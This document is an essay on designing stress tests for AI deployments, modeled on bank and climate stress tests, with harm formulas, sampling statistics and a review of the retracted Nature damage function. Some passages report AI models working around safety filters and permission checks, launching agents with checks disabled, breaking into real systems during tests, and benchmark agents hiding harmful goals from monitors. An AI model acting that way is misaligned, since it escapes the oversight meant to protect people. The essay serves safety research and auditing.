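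A sudden shock could be the theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A thief could run the model on other computers, where the developer could not monitor it or switch it off. Anthropic's security standard covers attacks by criminal groups, activists and corporate spies, but not by sophisticated insiders or the most capable state attackers. The company says no frontier developer currently meets a standard that would cover those too. The developer therefore already admits that it may not be able to prevent a scenario in which a government steals the weights.

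Monitoring can also fail while everything else keeps running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that block help with biological weapons did not run on traffic from the outside contractors who rate the model's answers. About 50,000 people had this unfiltered access. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the log of what they would have flagged, so nothing reached the reviewers. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse.

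That outage lasted eleven months because nobody noticed it. A tester who imagined a monitoring failure would probably assume that engineers find it within hours or days. The scenario should specify the time to discovery separately, because harm grows each day the outage lasts.

### The harm formula

The formula for expected loss on a loan has a fairly close counterpart:

harm = tasks × rate of harmful actions × share not caught × cost per case

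The number of tasks corresponds to the exposure, and the rate of harmful actions corresponds to the default probability. The share not caught, which is the fraction of harmful actions that get past the safeguards and monitoring, resembles the share lost on default because both measure how much of the damage the protections fail to prevent.

Suppose a deployment handles 10 million tasks a day, one task in a million involves a harmful action, and safeguards catch 90 percent of those actions. There are then 10 harmful actions a day, and 1 gets through. Now suppose skilled attackers find a way to disguise their requests, so the rate of harmful actions rises to 20 per million and the safeguards catch only 60 percent. There are then 200 harmful actions a day, and 80 get through.

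Whether 80 is too many depends on how many the developer can handle. Suppose its staff can handle 25 uncaught cases a day, where handling a case means tracing it after someone reports it, stopping the activity and repairing what they can. The table also shows what would happen if only one of the two numbers changed.

| Conditions | Harmful actions per million tasks | Share caught | Uncaught cases a day | Within capacity of 25? |
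|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 1 | 90% | 1 | Yes |
| More harmful actions | 20 | 90% | 20 | Yes |
| Weaker safeguards | 1 | 60% | 4 | Yes |
| Both together | 20 | 60% | 80 | No |

The staff could cope with either problem alone, so a tester who changed one number at a time, as in a sensitivity analysis, would conclude that the deployment was safe. But the two changes multiply each other, and a single group of attackers could cause both, which is a good reason to test them together.

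The shortfall also builds up. With 80 new cases a day and a capacity of 25, the backlog grows by 55 a day and reaches 550 after ten days. Even if conditions then return to normal, staff can clear only 24 old cases a day, so the backlog lasts another 23 days, and some of the harm may continue during that time.

These numbers are invented, but developers have published a few real ones. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1, in internal use, sometimes worked around safety filters or faulty permission checks, and very rarely started other agents with the checks disabled. It found this in fewer than 0.01 percent of the outputs it monitored, or fewer than 100 per million. OpenAI also monitors its own coding agents, and IT Brief Australia reported about 1,000 moderate alerts, many of them from staff deliberately testing the system, in five months and tens of millions of runs. Neither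 figure is a rate of harm. In Anthropic's cases the model was trying to complete the user's task, and much of this conduct may have done no damage. But both figures suggest that rates of a few dozen per million are worth taking seriously.

The share caught may be much lower than 90 percent in some parts of a deployment. Anthropic's monitors read all of some kinds of internal traffic, but only 0.2 percent or less of others. A monitor that reads a random 0.2 percent of traffic can catch at most about 0.2 percent of the harmful actions, however well it judges what it reads. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says that the cyber incidents behind the higher risk rating all took place on traffic with this low coverage. A tester should calculate the share caught separately for each use, as flood tests do for each area, because a good average over the whole deployment could hide a part that is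 almost unmonitored.

The last number in the formula, the cost per case, is the hardest to estimate. A bank cannot lose more on a loan than the borrower owes, but the loss from a harmful action by an AI system has no such limit. Suppose 999 cases in every 1,000 cost $100 each and the other one costs $10 million. The average is about $10,100, but a tester who looked at 200 cases would most likely see only $100 cases and conclude that the average was $100. Counting the cases in each category of harm and comparing the counts with capacity would therefore be better than converting everything into money.

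### Why rare rates are hard to measure

The example depends on the difference between one and twenty harmful actions per million tasks. Measuring rates that low requires a very large number of trials.

Suppose a tester runs *n* independent trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, or (1 − *p*)^*n*. The tester can look for the rate at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

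(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. If the rate were any higher, the chance of a clean record would be less than 5 percent. Statisticians say that the rate is below 3/*n* with 95 percent confidence.

A tester needs about 3 million trials without a failure to show that the failure rate is below one in a million. If a system completes only 400 trials without a failure, the tester can conclude only that the rate is below 0.75 percent. In a deployment with 10 million tasks a day, a rate below 0.75 percent could still mean up to 75,000 harmful actions a day.

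Testers usually need more trials than this calculation gives, because it assumes that the trials are independent. Testers often write one situation and vary the wording, and a model that handles one version well will probably handle the others well too. Nobody can read 3 million transcripts, so another AI model has to grade them. If the grader misses half of the failures, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles. The trials also have to resemble real use closely enough that the model does not recognize them as a test.

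Even a correct rate holds only for the conditions under which it was measured. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organizations' real systems during hacking tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a faulty setup had left the connection live. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed the model could have reached the internet. It later searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found the same four cases and no others as severe. That is one case per 47,000 transcripts in the first search and one per 120 million in the second. The second rate is so much lower only because the wider search included so many transcripts in which nothing of the kind could have happened. A stress test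 should measure the rate that applies once the setup has failed.

### Ways around the sample size

A tester can sometimes estimate how often a rare failure will occur without waiting for it to happen. *Forecasting Rare LLM Behaviors* (2025) does this by measuring, for each question, how likely the model is to give a harmful answer. Almost all of these probabilities are tiny, but the highest ones rise fairly regularly as the number of questions grows. The paper measures this rise across 900 questions and extrapolates it to forecast the risk at 90,000, with errors mostly within a factor of ten.

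That is impressive for such a small sample, and a developer could use it to judge whether a problem is likely to appear once a day or thousands of times. But it may not be precise enough to compare with capacity. If the forecast were 80 uncaught cases a day, the true number could be from 8 to 800, so the developer could not tell whether a capacity of 25 a day would be enough.

*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how OpenAI takes real conversations between users and an older model, removes the last answer, and has the new model write one instead. OpenAI then counts the bad answers to forecast how common they will be after release. For a study of several releases, it analyzed about 1.3 million conversations, with personal identifiers removed. The median forecast error was a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast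 would be about 15 or 7 per 100,000.

The largest errors were much worse. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the research paper on the method by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports one forecast for GPT-5.4 that was too low by a factor of 21. The forecast was for how often the model would use a web browser as a calculator and present this as a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real rate after release was 35.2. The paper attributes most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated tools and the real ones. Engineers can probably reduce these differences.

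The simulation was also only slightly more accurate than assuming that nothing would change from one model to the next. Its predictions were closer in 11 of 20 categories of bad behavior, which is hardly better than chance. It did better on large changes, which matter more, and was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates had changed by at least half.

The method has two limits as a stress test. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behavior rarer than one in 200,000 messages (five per million), so it could not confirm the ordinary rate in the worked example. It also replays past conversations, so it forecasts behavior under ordinary conditions, much like the baseline in a bank test. OpenAI says red teaming and other targeted tests are still necessary for rare failures.

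A tester could adapt the method to adverse conditions, for example by replaying a larger share of hostile conversations or giving the simulated agent wider permissions. OpenAI already simulates the tools its coding agents use, and another AI model could barely tell the simulated runs from real ones. Such a test could examine how an agent behaves with dangerous permissions without exposing real people to it, as the AISI exercise did.

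### Building the scenarios

A tester also needs a way to produce scenarios that match how people use the system. *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (Choong, Greene and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that starts with the users. Its worksheet, by researchers from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and Carnegie Mellon University, has six parts: the use, the sector, the people it affects directly and indirectly, the intended outcomes, the expected good and bad effects, and the measures of success.

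The researchers tried it with 17 experts from the American financial sector, in meetings that typically lasted an hour. The experts described six uses, including cyber defense, credit memos and reports of suspicious transactions. The researchers then used Claude Sonnet 4 to expand these into 107 more detailed situations. The model wrote titles and short descriptions first, then the users, benefits, risks and measures, and finally a full story with an objective for the testers. Two researchers checked all the output from each step before the model began the next.

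All six uses were internal to the banks. The experts repeatedly said that their industry "can't get it wrong" with customers, and they seemed to regard uses that affect customers as riskier. In an obvious slow-change scenario, banks would later give the same systems to customers, and the 107 situations may not cover the new risks.

Choong and colleagues' scenarios are mostly descriptions of particular uses. In a climate test, they would be closer to the list of loans than to the flood. A tester needs these descriptions because estimating the effect of a monitoring failure requires knowing what the system routinely does. But someone still has to add the adverse events and decide how severe they should be. The researchers wrote a checklist for judging whether a scenario is ready to use, but they have not yet formally tested it with experts.

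In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether easy-to-run tests could predict which models would pursue a harmful goal and hide it from a monitor. They argue that a model would need a bad motive, the ability to act on it, and the ability to evade monitoring, all at once. They scored 13 models on each of these with 29 sets of test tasks, then multiplied the three scores so that a very low score on any one would make the overall score low.

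The prediction was checked with 400 test cases in a contained environment. The cases cover four kinds of danger, such as an agent attacking competing agents or several agents cooperating to get around a restriction. Each kind has five scenarios, and each scenario has 20 versions. In one scenario, an agent running short of memory on a shared computer can solve the problem by shutting down another agent's work. A case counts as a failure only if the model completes the harmful goal and the monitor, an older AI model, misses it. This definition combines two of the numbers in the harm formula, the rate of harmful actions and the share not caught.

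Models with higher scores failed more often. Across the 13 models, the correlation between the score and the average failure rate was 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. It fell to 0.57 when the researchers also compared individual scenarios. The score is therefore a reasonable guide to which models need the most attention, but a less reliable guide to where a particular model will fail.

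The suite could also help a developer compare safeguards. One model, Qwen3.5-27B, failed in 32 percent of the cases. Extra training against its weaknesses brought this down to 25 percent, and a monitor with information about the model's usual methods of evasion brought it down further, to 22 percent. A stress test would need such comparisons to show which safeguard is worth adopting.

The failure rates would be meaningless in the harm formula. Huang and colleagues designed the cases to bring out bad behavior, and some of the instructions practically require it. In one case, the agent's instructions are to copy malicious code to a hidden place before deleting the original. A failure there is useful evidence that the model will follow a harmful instruction and conceal it, but it doesn't show how often the model would do this unprompted. The 20 versions of each scenario also differ only in surface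 details, so the 400 cases provide much less independent evidence than 400 distinct scenarios would. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they have validated the score only against simulated failures, because waiting for real ones would be too dangerous.

### Whether anyone could audit the result

A bank's stress test rests on an accounting identity: what the bank owns equals what it owes plus its capital. If a loan loses €1 million and nothing else changes, capital falls by €1 million, and an auditor can check both figures. A stress test of an AI deployment would have no such identity to rely on, even with good scenarios and large enough samples. The harm mostly falls on people outside the company, who may never find out what caused it, and it may not appear in the developer's accounts at all.

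Choong and colleagues encountered a version of this problem in banking. A bank can count the suspicious-transaction reports an AI system helps write, but it rarely learns whether they led the police to a criminal. The researchers expect similar trouble in health care and education, where it is hard to connect a single AI answer with a patient's health or a pupil's learning years later.

The objection seems right about any estimate of total harm in money. If a developer announced that a scenario had an expected harm of $4 million, nobody could check the figure. But the objection is weaker against a test that counts specific events and compares their number with the capacity to handle them. An auditor can sample the logs, look for harmful actions that the monitor missed, and estimate the share it caught. The auditor can also run a drill that sends the response team 80 realistic cases in a day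 to see how many it handles.

Forecasts can be checked in a similar way. Williams and colleagues fixed their method of measuring each kind of behavior before release, then applied it to real conversations afterward, which is how they found the factor-of-21 error. The 30-year climate projections can't be checked this way for decades, so an AI test could be easier to verify than some of the climate tests it is modeled on. But the same AI grader produced both the forecast and the later count, so if it misses a certain kind of harm, the two numbers will agree and both will be too low.

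All of these checks need records, which may be missing when they are most needed. During the eleven-month filter outage, Anthropic had no log of flagged messages, but it kept transcripts that it could search later. For the deleted computing jobs, it had no monitoring record, so it could not confirm its belief that the agent had simply made a mistake. To pass an audit, a developer would have to keep logs that remain available when the system they cover fails.

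These checks also need different levels of access. OpenAI found that outsiders can run its simulation on WildChat, a public collection of conversations, but with an average error of a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 on OpenAI's own recent data. An outside party can therefore make a rough forecast without the developer's help, but it cannot work out the share caught or the capacity to respond, because only the developer has the monitoring records and knows how many people are on duty. The developer will have to supply much of the data, as banks do, no matter who chooses the scenarios.

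## How severe the scenarios should be

A stress test reveals little if its scenarios are so mild that every firm passes or so extreme that every firm fails. Supervisors usually aim for scenarios that are "severe but plausible", meaning that they are bad enough to expose weaknesses that ordinary conditions hide but could come about through causes the tester can name.

History helps supervisors choose recession scenarios that are both plausible and severe. A scenario with 10 percent unemployment is plausible if unemployment has reached that level before, and severe if it has done so only twice in a century. If a bank complains that the test is unfair, the supervisor can point to the historical record.

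Climate testers have no such record. They can argue that 3°C of warming could happen, but they can't say whether the chance is one in five or one in five hundred. Emambakhsh (2026), a financial stability expert at the ECB, describes climate scenarios in *NGFS Scenarios In Action* as "the bookends of plausible futures", neither the most likely outcomes nor the most desirable. The tester still has to decide how wide a range the scenarios should cover.

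Some researchers assign probabilities to climate scenarios. The EDHEC Climate Institute, part of a French business school, adds two extreme scenarios to seven from the NGFS and gives the scenarios unequal weights. These weights make the researchers' judgment explicit, which is useful, but there is no record to check them against.

### How mild the early climate scenarios were

The ECB said the scenarios in its 2022 test were not adverse. Even with a sudden jump in the carbon price, the EU economy still grew, only more slowly, whereas in an ordinary bank test it would shrink. In the 30-year scenario with no new climate policies, European output still grew by more than half by 2050. The Bank of England chose a harsher path for warming but left out migration and conflict, which could be among the most damaging effects of warming.

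A severe scenario can still show growth over 30 years, because investment and new technology will probably make the world richer in most futures. The NGFS scenarios start from a projection in which world output rises from $112 trillion in 2015 to $281 trillion in 2050 without climate damage (Ju, Anz and colleagues, 2025, *Note on key assumptions of NGFS long-term scenarios Phase V*). The largest loss for 2050 in the NGFS's 2024 scenarios is 15 percent. That would leave output at about $239 trillion, still more than twice the 2015 figure, and reduce average growth from about 2.7 to 2.2 percent a year.

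A 15 percent loss of output spread over decades might barely hurt a bank. Loans go bad when borrowers earn less than they planned, and most firms can adjust their plans to half a point less growth a year. A 5 percent fall in output within a single year would probably bankrupt more firms, so a scenario's severity depends on how fast the damage arrives as well as on its size.

The NGFS has since added scenarios that last only five years. In one of them, droughts, heatwaves and wildfires strike in 2026, and floods and storms follow in 2027. European output falls almost 5 percent below its baseline, which Emambakhsh suggests could rival the financial crisis of 2009. Even these scenarios may not be severe enough for some purposes. ISDA, the trade association for the derivatives market, found them "relatively mild and back-loaded" compared with recent supervisory tests, according to the consultancy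 iason. ISDA was concerned with the securities that banks trade daily, whose prices can collapse within a week.

Stress testers can make a scenario harsher by combining shocks that have each happened before. The NGFS (2026) did this with a run of bad weather tied to El Niño and La Niña, the warm and cool phases of a natural cycle in the Pacific. In its scenario, Europe has drought and heatwaves in 2025, drought alone in 2026, and heatwaves and floods in 2027, and then the pattern repeats. A European exercise that tested the EU's plan to cut emissions by 55 percent by 2030 also combined shocks. One of its three scenarios added the recession assumptions from the 2023 bank test to the climate shocks. Critics can still object that such a combination is unlikely, even though its parts are realistic.

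Assumptions about warming and the damage it will do can also make a scenario mild, though less visibly. In Current Policies, the NGFS scenario with the least climate action, governments keep the policies they already have. The NGFS (2024) also switched to median assumptions about warming and damage, from more adverse ones in earlier versions. If the models are right, warming and damage are each as likely to be worse than assumed as better. A bank stress test is meant to assume an economy worse than the median forecast.

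Climate scientists distinguish more clearly between the baseline and the bad case. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Ziehn, 2026) describes a new set of scenarios for climate models, including medium levels of climate change based on current policy and separate high levels for exploring the worst risks. A supervisor could do the same, using current policy as the baseline rather than as the bad case.

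### Turning warming into lost output

The NGFS had used adverse assumptions earlier because it thought its old damage function probably understated losses. A damage function is a formula that converts warming into lost economic output. The simplest common type is quadratic:

loss = *a* × *T*²

A quadratic damage function sets the loss at *aT*² percent of output, where *T* is the warming in degrees Celsius and *a* is a number the economist estimates, so doubling the warming always quadruples the loss. Some models have projected losses of only 2 percent of output at 3°C, according to Altiorem's *Recalibrating climate risk*, which summarizes a report criticizing such functions. For a quadratic function to give that loss, *a* must be 2 ÷ 9, or about 0.22.

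Economists can check the formula only against the small amount of warming that has already happened. Suppose a second economist adds a steeper term, invented here for illustration, so that the loss is 0.22 × *T*² + 0.02 × *T*⁶.

| Warming | Loss with the quadratic function | Loss with the steeper term added |
|---|---|---|
| 1°C | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 2°C | 0.9% | 2.2% |
| 3°C | 2% | 17% |
| 4°C | 3.6% | 85% |

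At 1°C the two functions differ by 0.02 percent of output, but at 3°C one predicts minor damage and the other a catastrophe. Past economic data can't show which function is right, because the difference at 1°C is far smaller than the variation from other causes.

The report that Altiorem summarizes draws on the views of 68 climate scientists and proposes that the NGFS should report losses of 44 to 88 percent at 3°C. These scientists know more about ice sheets and rainfall than about how economies would respond, so their answers are good evidence that 2 percent is too low but weaker evidence for any particular higher number.

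Ju and colleagues explain that the NGFS derives its damage function from statistics on how past weather affected output. The function is not quadratic, although critics at Carbon Tracker describe it that way in *New NGFS Scenarios Represent Progress on Climate Risk Implications for Financial Institutions*. Using past data avoids choosing a curve by hand, but the function cannot include extremes that have never occurred or the effects of rising seas. It also ignores future adaptation, which would tend to make the estimated losses too high.

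The results depend heavily on how long the damage from warming lasts, which Ju and colleagues call an unresolved question. Suppose a degree of warming cuts growth by 1 percentage point in the year it arrives. If growth recovers the next year, output is about 1 percent lower than it would have been. If growth stays 1 point lower for ten years, output is almost 10 percent lower. If growth never recovers, output is 22 percent lower after 25 years, even though the first year's data look the same in all three cases.

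### What the functions leave out

Carbon Tracker, a think tank that studies the financial risks of climate change, criticizes the NGFS mainly for leaving out tipping points, thresholds beyond which part of the climate changes into a different state. It quotes Sandy Trust of Britain's Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, who compared the NGFS approach to assessing what would happen if the Titanic hit an iceberg while "excluding from our model the possibility that the ship could sink".

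One such change would be the collapse of the Atlantic current that warms northern Europe. Carbon Tracker cites research suggesting that this could cut the potential output of wheat and corn by about two-thirds. Agriculture makes up only about 4 percent of the world economy, so a model that subtracted two-thirds of agricultural output would show a loss of less than 3 percent. That would understate the damage, because everyone needs food and a sector's share of output is a poor measure of how much the rest of the economy depends on it.

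The NGFS accepts that its scenarios omit tipping points and migration, and that the true losses could be larger. It published a separate note on tipping points in November 2025 (NGFS, 2025). A stress tester could include the collapse of an ocean current in a scenario without knowing its probability, provided they showed that it could happen. Timing is the harder question, because the current might take decades to fail, while many business loans last a few years. A realistic collapse could therefore do little damage to the loans a bank holds today but ruin the region where it hopes to lend later.

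### The damage function that Nature retracted

In November 2024, the NGFS adopted a new damage function in Phase V, the fifth version of its long-term scenarios. The function came from "The economic commitment of climate change", which Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research had published in *Nature* that year. The paper covered about 1,600 regions over four decades, according to the Wall Street Journal report *Climate Change Study Predicting Dire Economic Damage Is Retracted* (Woodward and Ballard, 2025).

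The old function used only average temperature. The new one also included swings in temperature, yearly rainfall, the number of wet days and extreme daily rain, and it let a shock affect growth for up to ten years. From Phase IV, the previous version, to Phase V, the projected loss of world output in 2050 rose from 2 to 7 percent under Net Zero 2050, the scenario with strong climate policies, and from 5 to 15 percent under Current Policies. The NGFS attributed most of the increase to the longer-lasting effects, and the switch to median assumptions probably kept it from being larger.

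In August 2025 *Nature* published two critiques. The first showed that the results depended heavily on Uzbekistan, whose economic data were inaccurate. According to Woodward and Ballard, who trace the problem to data from 1995 to 1999, removing Uzbekistan reduced the projected loss in 2100 from 62 percent to 23 percent. A few very wrong growth figures can have this effect if they coincide with unusual weather, because the weather then appears to have caused the swings in growth.

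The second critique was that the paper had not accounted for correlation between neighboring regions, which probably made its estimates look too precise. Neighboring regions often share the same heatwave and national recession, so 1,600 regions provide much less independent evidence than 1,600 unrelated ones would.

Kotz and colleagues corrected the data, changed their method and released a new analysis that month. The NGFS (2024) added a notice to its Phase V page saying that the revision had "limited impacts on results" but had not yet passed peer review. *Nature* retracted the paper on December 3, 2025. The researchers said they broadly agreed with the issues raised, in a statement published by Retraction Watch (2025), a site that tracks withdrawn research. They said through PIK (2025) that the changes were "too substantial for a correction", and they planned to submit a new version.

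The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., a longtime critic of such research, complained about the delay in *A Huge Retraction, the Usual Playbook, and Reason for Optimism* (2025), saying that *Nature* had known of fatal flaws for more than 18 months. If that is right, the journal knew about them before the NGFS adopted the function.

The size of the error depends on the comparison. Removing Uzbekistan cut the loss for 2100 by more than half. But *Climate economics isn't broken*, EDHEC Climate Institute's defense of the field, notes that the loss for 2050 fell only from 19 to 17 percent when Kotz and colleagues corrected the data and revised their method. EDHEC also reports that its own estimates, from different data, have the same sign and order of magnitude. This is real but loose support, because 8 percent and 17 percent would also have the same order of magnitude.

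EDHEC also mentions a critique published by the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks. According to the critique, the function exaggerates losses because it adds up the yearly effects at full strength when they ought to fade. In the earlier example, if the 1-point loss of growth faded evenly to nothing over ten years, output would end up a little over 5 percent lower, not almost 10. The banks have an interest in lower estimates, but it is reasonable to ask whether the effects fade.

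EDHEC, responding to people who used the retraction to dismiss climate economics, agrees with the actuaries that research of this kind generally leaves out tipping points, which could add substantially to the damage. Correcting the paper therefore settles only part of the argument about severity. According to Altiorem, the revised mid-century estimate ranges from 6 to 31 percent. Stress testers should be more interested in the top of that range than in the middle, which would matter most to a forecaster.

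### One source, many users

The NGFS kept Phase V available and told users to bear the retraction in mind. Its statement listed what the error did not affect, including the results for transition risk alone and the short-term scenarios (NGFS, 2025). The NGFS promised to update the method in its next long-term scenarios, due at the end of 2026, and said a new independent scientific committee would advise on them.

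The next version, Phase VI, will probably not be a complete overhaul. The NGFS's *From Principles to Practice* (2026) lists better assessment of physical risk among Phase VI's aims but leaves possible changes to the wider modeling framework to Phase VII. PIK's project page, *NGFS VI (CW)*, emphasizes ease of use and smoother production. By late October 2026, almost a year after the retraction, the NGFS had not listed Phase VI among its publications, so users still had no replacement for the withdrawn estimates.

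The episode shows that a test's result can depend more on the version of the model than on the climate policy it assumes. In Phase IV, the projected loss in 2050 was 3 percentage points higher under Current Policies than under Net Zero 2050. Under Current Policies, the projected loss was 10 percentage points higher in Phase V than in Phase IV.

An error in a shared source also spreads to everyone who uses it. If ten supervisors had each built their own damage function, some would probably have been too high and others too low, and comparing them would have revealed a problem. When all ten use the same function, their results agree, which can look like confirmation. The NGFS had 152 members in January 2026. PIK also helped build the NGFS scenarios, so the function and the scenarios came partly from the same institute.

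Forvis Mazars' *NGFS phase V climate risk scenarios* reports that the ECB and the Bank of England had used Phase II for their stress tests, Singapore's supervisor Phase III, and those of Hong Kong and Japan Phase IV, so the retracted function did not affect their results. But if the NGFS was right that its older functions were likely to understate losses, these tests may all have erred in the opposite direction.

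Common scenarios still have advantages. Supervisors can compare results across countries, and outsiders found the Uzbek error because Kotz and colleagues had published their data, which a private consultancy might not have done. Publishing each scenario with two or three damage functions from separate research groups would be better than abandoning common scenarios. Users could then see whether a bank's result depended on the choice of damage function.

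### Setting severity from past AI incidents

People writing scenarios for an AI deployment have even less history to work with, but past incidents can still help set particular numbers. Anthropic's biological filters were off for eleven months on some traffic, so a scenario with a monitoring failure of that length is plausible. The tester could combine that failure with a wave of skilled attacks, much as the NGFS combines a drought with a flood.

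The worst incident so far is a poor upper limit for the severity of future ones. Suppose 20 incidents have been recorded, and later ones come from the same mix of causes. The next incident is equally likely to hold any rank among the 21, so the chance that it is the worst is 1 in 21. The chance that at least one of the next 20 incidents is worse than all of the first 20 is one half. If models become more capable in the meantime, that chance is probably higher.

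In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) call the habit of judging future risks only by past ones the Lucretius problem, after the Roman poet who observed that people think the largest river they have seen is the largest there is. They add that nobody has observed or even imagined many possible AI disasters, so analysts cannot assign them probabilities.

### Setting severity from expert judgment

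Carpenter and colleagues propose that one group write detailed stories of catastrophes and another group, experienced in insurance, estimate how likely each catastrophe is and what it would cost. Repeating the process uncovers disasters that no one had imagined before. Their mathematical model extends one that insurers use, in which disasters occur at random and each causes a loss of random size. The expected yearly loss is then the average number of disasters a year times the average loss from each.

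An analyst who relied only on history would put the loss from AI catastrophes that have never happened at zero. Suppose writers imagine three, and insurers give them these invented figures:

| Imagined disaster | Chance per year | Loss if it happens | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on hospital records | 1% | $20 billion | $0.2 billion |
| Failure of a payment network | 0.5% | $100 billion | $0.5 billion |
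| Engineered epidemic | 0.1% | $1 trillion | $1 billion |

The total is $1.7 billion a year, which is surely a better estimate than zero. But more than half of it comes from the epidemic, whose probability the insurers know least about. If that probability were 1 percent, the total would be $10.7 billion, and if it were 0.01 percent, $0.8 billion. The exercise is more useful for identifying which disasters matter than for estimating the total reliably.

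Carpenter and colleagues recommend keeping the two groups independent, which makes sense because people may become attached to a story they have written. They also want the stories to include a lot of causal detail. Detail shows where someone could have prevented the disaster, but it can also mislead, because readers often find a long, specific story more convincing than a vague one even though every added step makes it less likely. If a story has five steps and each has a 50 percent chance of following from the one before, the chance of all five happening is about 3 percent.

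### Pricing disasters that have not happened

The US government already runs a similar exercise for terrorism. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, propose copying it for AI. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, Congress created a program in which the government shares the cost of very large terrorist attacks with insurers. Since 2016 the Treasury has collected data from insurers each year, and in one part of this "data call" they estimate what they would lose in an imaginary attack.

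In the 2026 scenario, terrorists hijack a cargo plane full of fuel and blow it up over several data centers in Virginia, and at about the same time attack a large cloud provider with malware. The Treasury supplies the coordinates of the crash and the kinds of buildings it hits, and assumes the cloud service comes back within a week. Each insurer then estimates its losses from damaged property, interrupted business and disability claims, and how much it and the government would each pay. In an earlier case involving nuclear power plants, the total exceeded $240 billion.

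All but small insurers have had to take part since 2017, and at least 90 percent of the relevant firms respond. The terrorism program costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year. Carpenter and colleagues want the government to apply the Treasury's method to AI catastrophes by writing scenarios for insurers to price.

Carpenter and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that AI disasters might be global and set off further disasters, so a method built for a bomb in one city could not be used for them. They reply that many of the harms, such as a cyberattack, would be familiar to insurers whatever the cause, and that insuring terrorism also looked hopeless in 2001. The second is that official disaster scenarios would spread panic and hold back useful technology. Carpenter and colleagues think insurers would have the opposite effect, because they would give less weight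 to the least plausible catastrophes.

The second reply is doubtful because the Treasury asks insurers what an attack would cost if it happened, not how likely it is. Their answers therefore do little to rule out an implausible scenario. An AI version would also need to ask for probabilities, as Carpenter's earlier paper suggests.

Insurers would also count mainly the losses their policies cover. The title of Allen (2026), *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, indicates that insurers are pulling back from AI. An insurer that excludes AI from its policies could report a small loss from a disaster that hurt many people. The survey would therefore have to ask about total damage, including uninsured damage.

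Even so, the proposal would help with one of the hardest parts of an AI stress test, which is estimating the cost per case in the harm formula. A developer that has never seen a serious case can only guess at this figure. Insurers can estimate the cost of a week-long cloud outage, whether terrorists or an AI agent caused it. But they cannot say how often a particular model would cause such an outage, so the tester would still have to measure or assume that rate.

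### Release-day capability or later capability

The remaining way to set severity is to project what AI systems will be able to do. A tester could instead use the abilities a model shows on its release date, which anyone can measure, but the deployment will change after that date. Attackers can also use newer models from other companies, so the threat may grow even if the deployment stays the same.

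Suppose a developer can handle 25 uncaught cases of harm a day, and a severe attack on release day would produce 10. If attackers become capable enough to double that number every four months, the same attack would produce 20 cases a day after four months and about 28 after six. The developer would pass a test based on release-day capability, but the attack would exceed what it can handle in a little over five months.

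A developer might fairly object that this would penalize a model for future abilities nobody has shown it to have. The doubling rate is also a guess, and if every tester took it from the same forecast, they would all share its errors, just as supervisors share the errors in the NGFS's scenarios. These are good reasons to run both versions and report the results separately. The tester could also use two growth rates from separate sources, one near the middle of expert forecasts and one near the top, so that the median isn't mistaken for the severe case.

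Some climate stress tests have brought later conditions into an earlier period, as the Bank of England did with late-century warming. A test confined to the likely climate of the next few years would have missed the risk the Bank wanted to study. An AI tester needs to look only months ahead, but should look at least as far as the next test. The Federal Reserve's yearly bank stress test leaves a generous margin by looking nine quarters ahead.

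## Who writes the scenario and who runs the calculation in finance

Whoever writes a scenario decides how severe it is, and a bank that wrote its own would be tempted to make it mild. Supervisors usually prevent this by writing the scenario themselves. But someone also has to supply the data, run the model that turns the scenario into losses, and check the result. A firm that does any of these jobs can influence the result.

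| Kind of test | Writes the scenario | Supplies the data | Runs the model | Checks the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-down test | Supervisor | Firm, largely through its regular reports | Supervisor | Supervisor |
| Constrained bottom-up test | Supervisor | Firm | Firm | Supervisor |
| Firm's internal test | Firm | Firm | Firm | Firm, with some review by the supervisor |
| Reverse stress test | Firm, to reach a loss that the supervisor sets | Firm | Firm | Supervisor |

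The last row describes the kind of reverse stress test that the European Central Bank ran in 2026. A firm can also run such a test privately and choose the loss itself. In every row, the firm supplies most of the data because it knows best whom it has lent to and on what terms. In a top-down test, the supervisor checks its own work, which can also be a weakness.

### One scenario, very different losses

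Every bank in the Bank of England's climate exercise received the same scenarios. About a fifth of the banks' most significant corporate exposures were to companies that had also borrowed from another participant, so the Bank could compare different lenders' expected losses on the same borrower. On average, the highest estimate was around ten times the lowest.

Some of this gap was legitimate, because a loan with good collateral loses less than an unsecured loan to the same borrower. But the banks also disagreed about whether borrowers would carry out their plans to cut emissions, and the scenario could not settle that for each company.

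Bank of England staff then calculated what losses would have been if every lender had used the lowest estimate for each shared borrower, and if every lender had used the highest. In the early-action scenario, losses on these borrowers would have been 0.21 times the submitted figure with the lowest estimates and 2.31 times with the highest.

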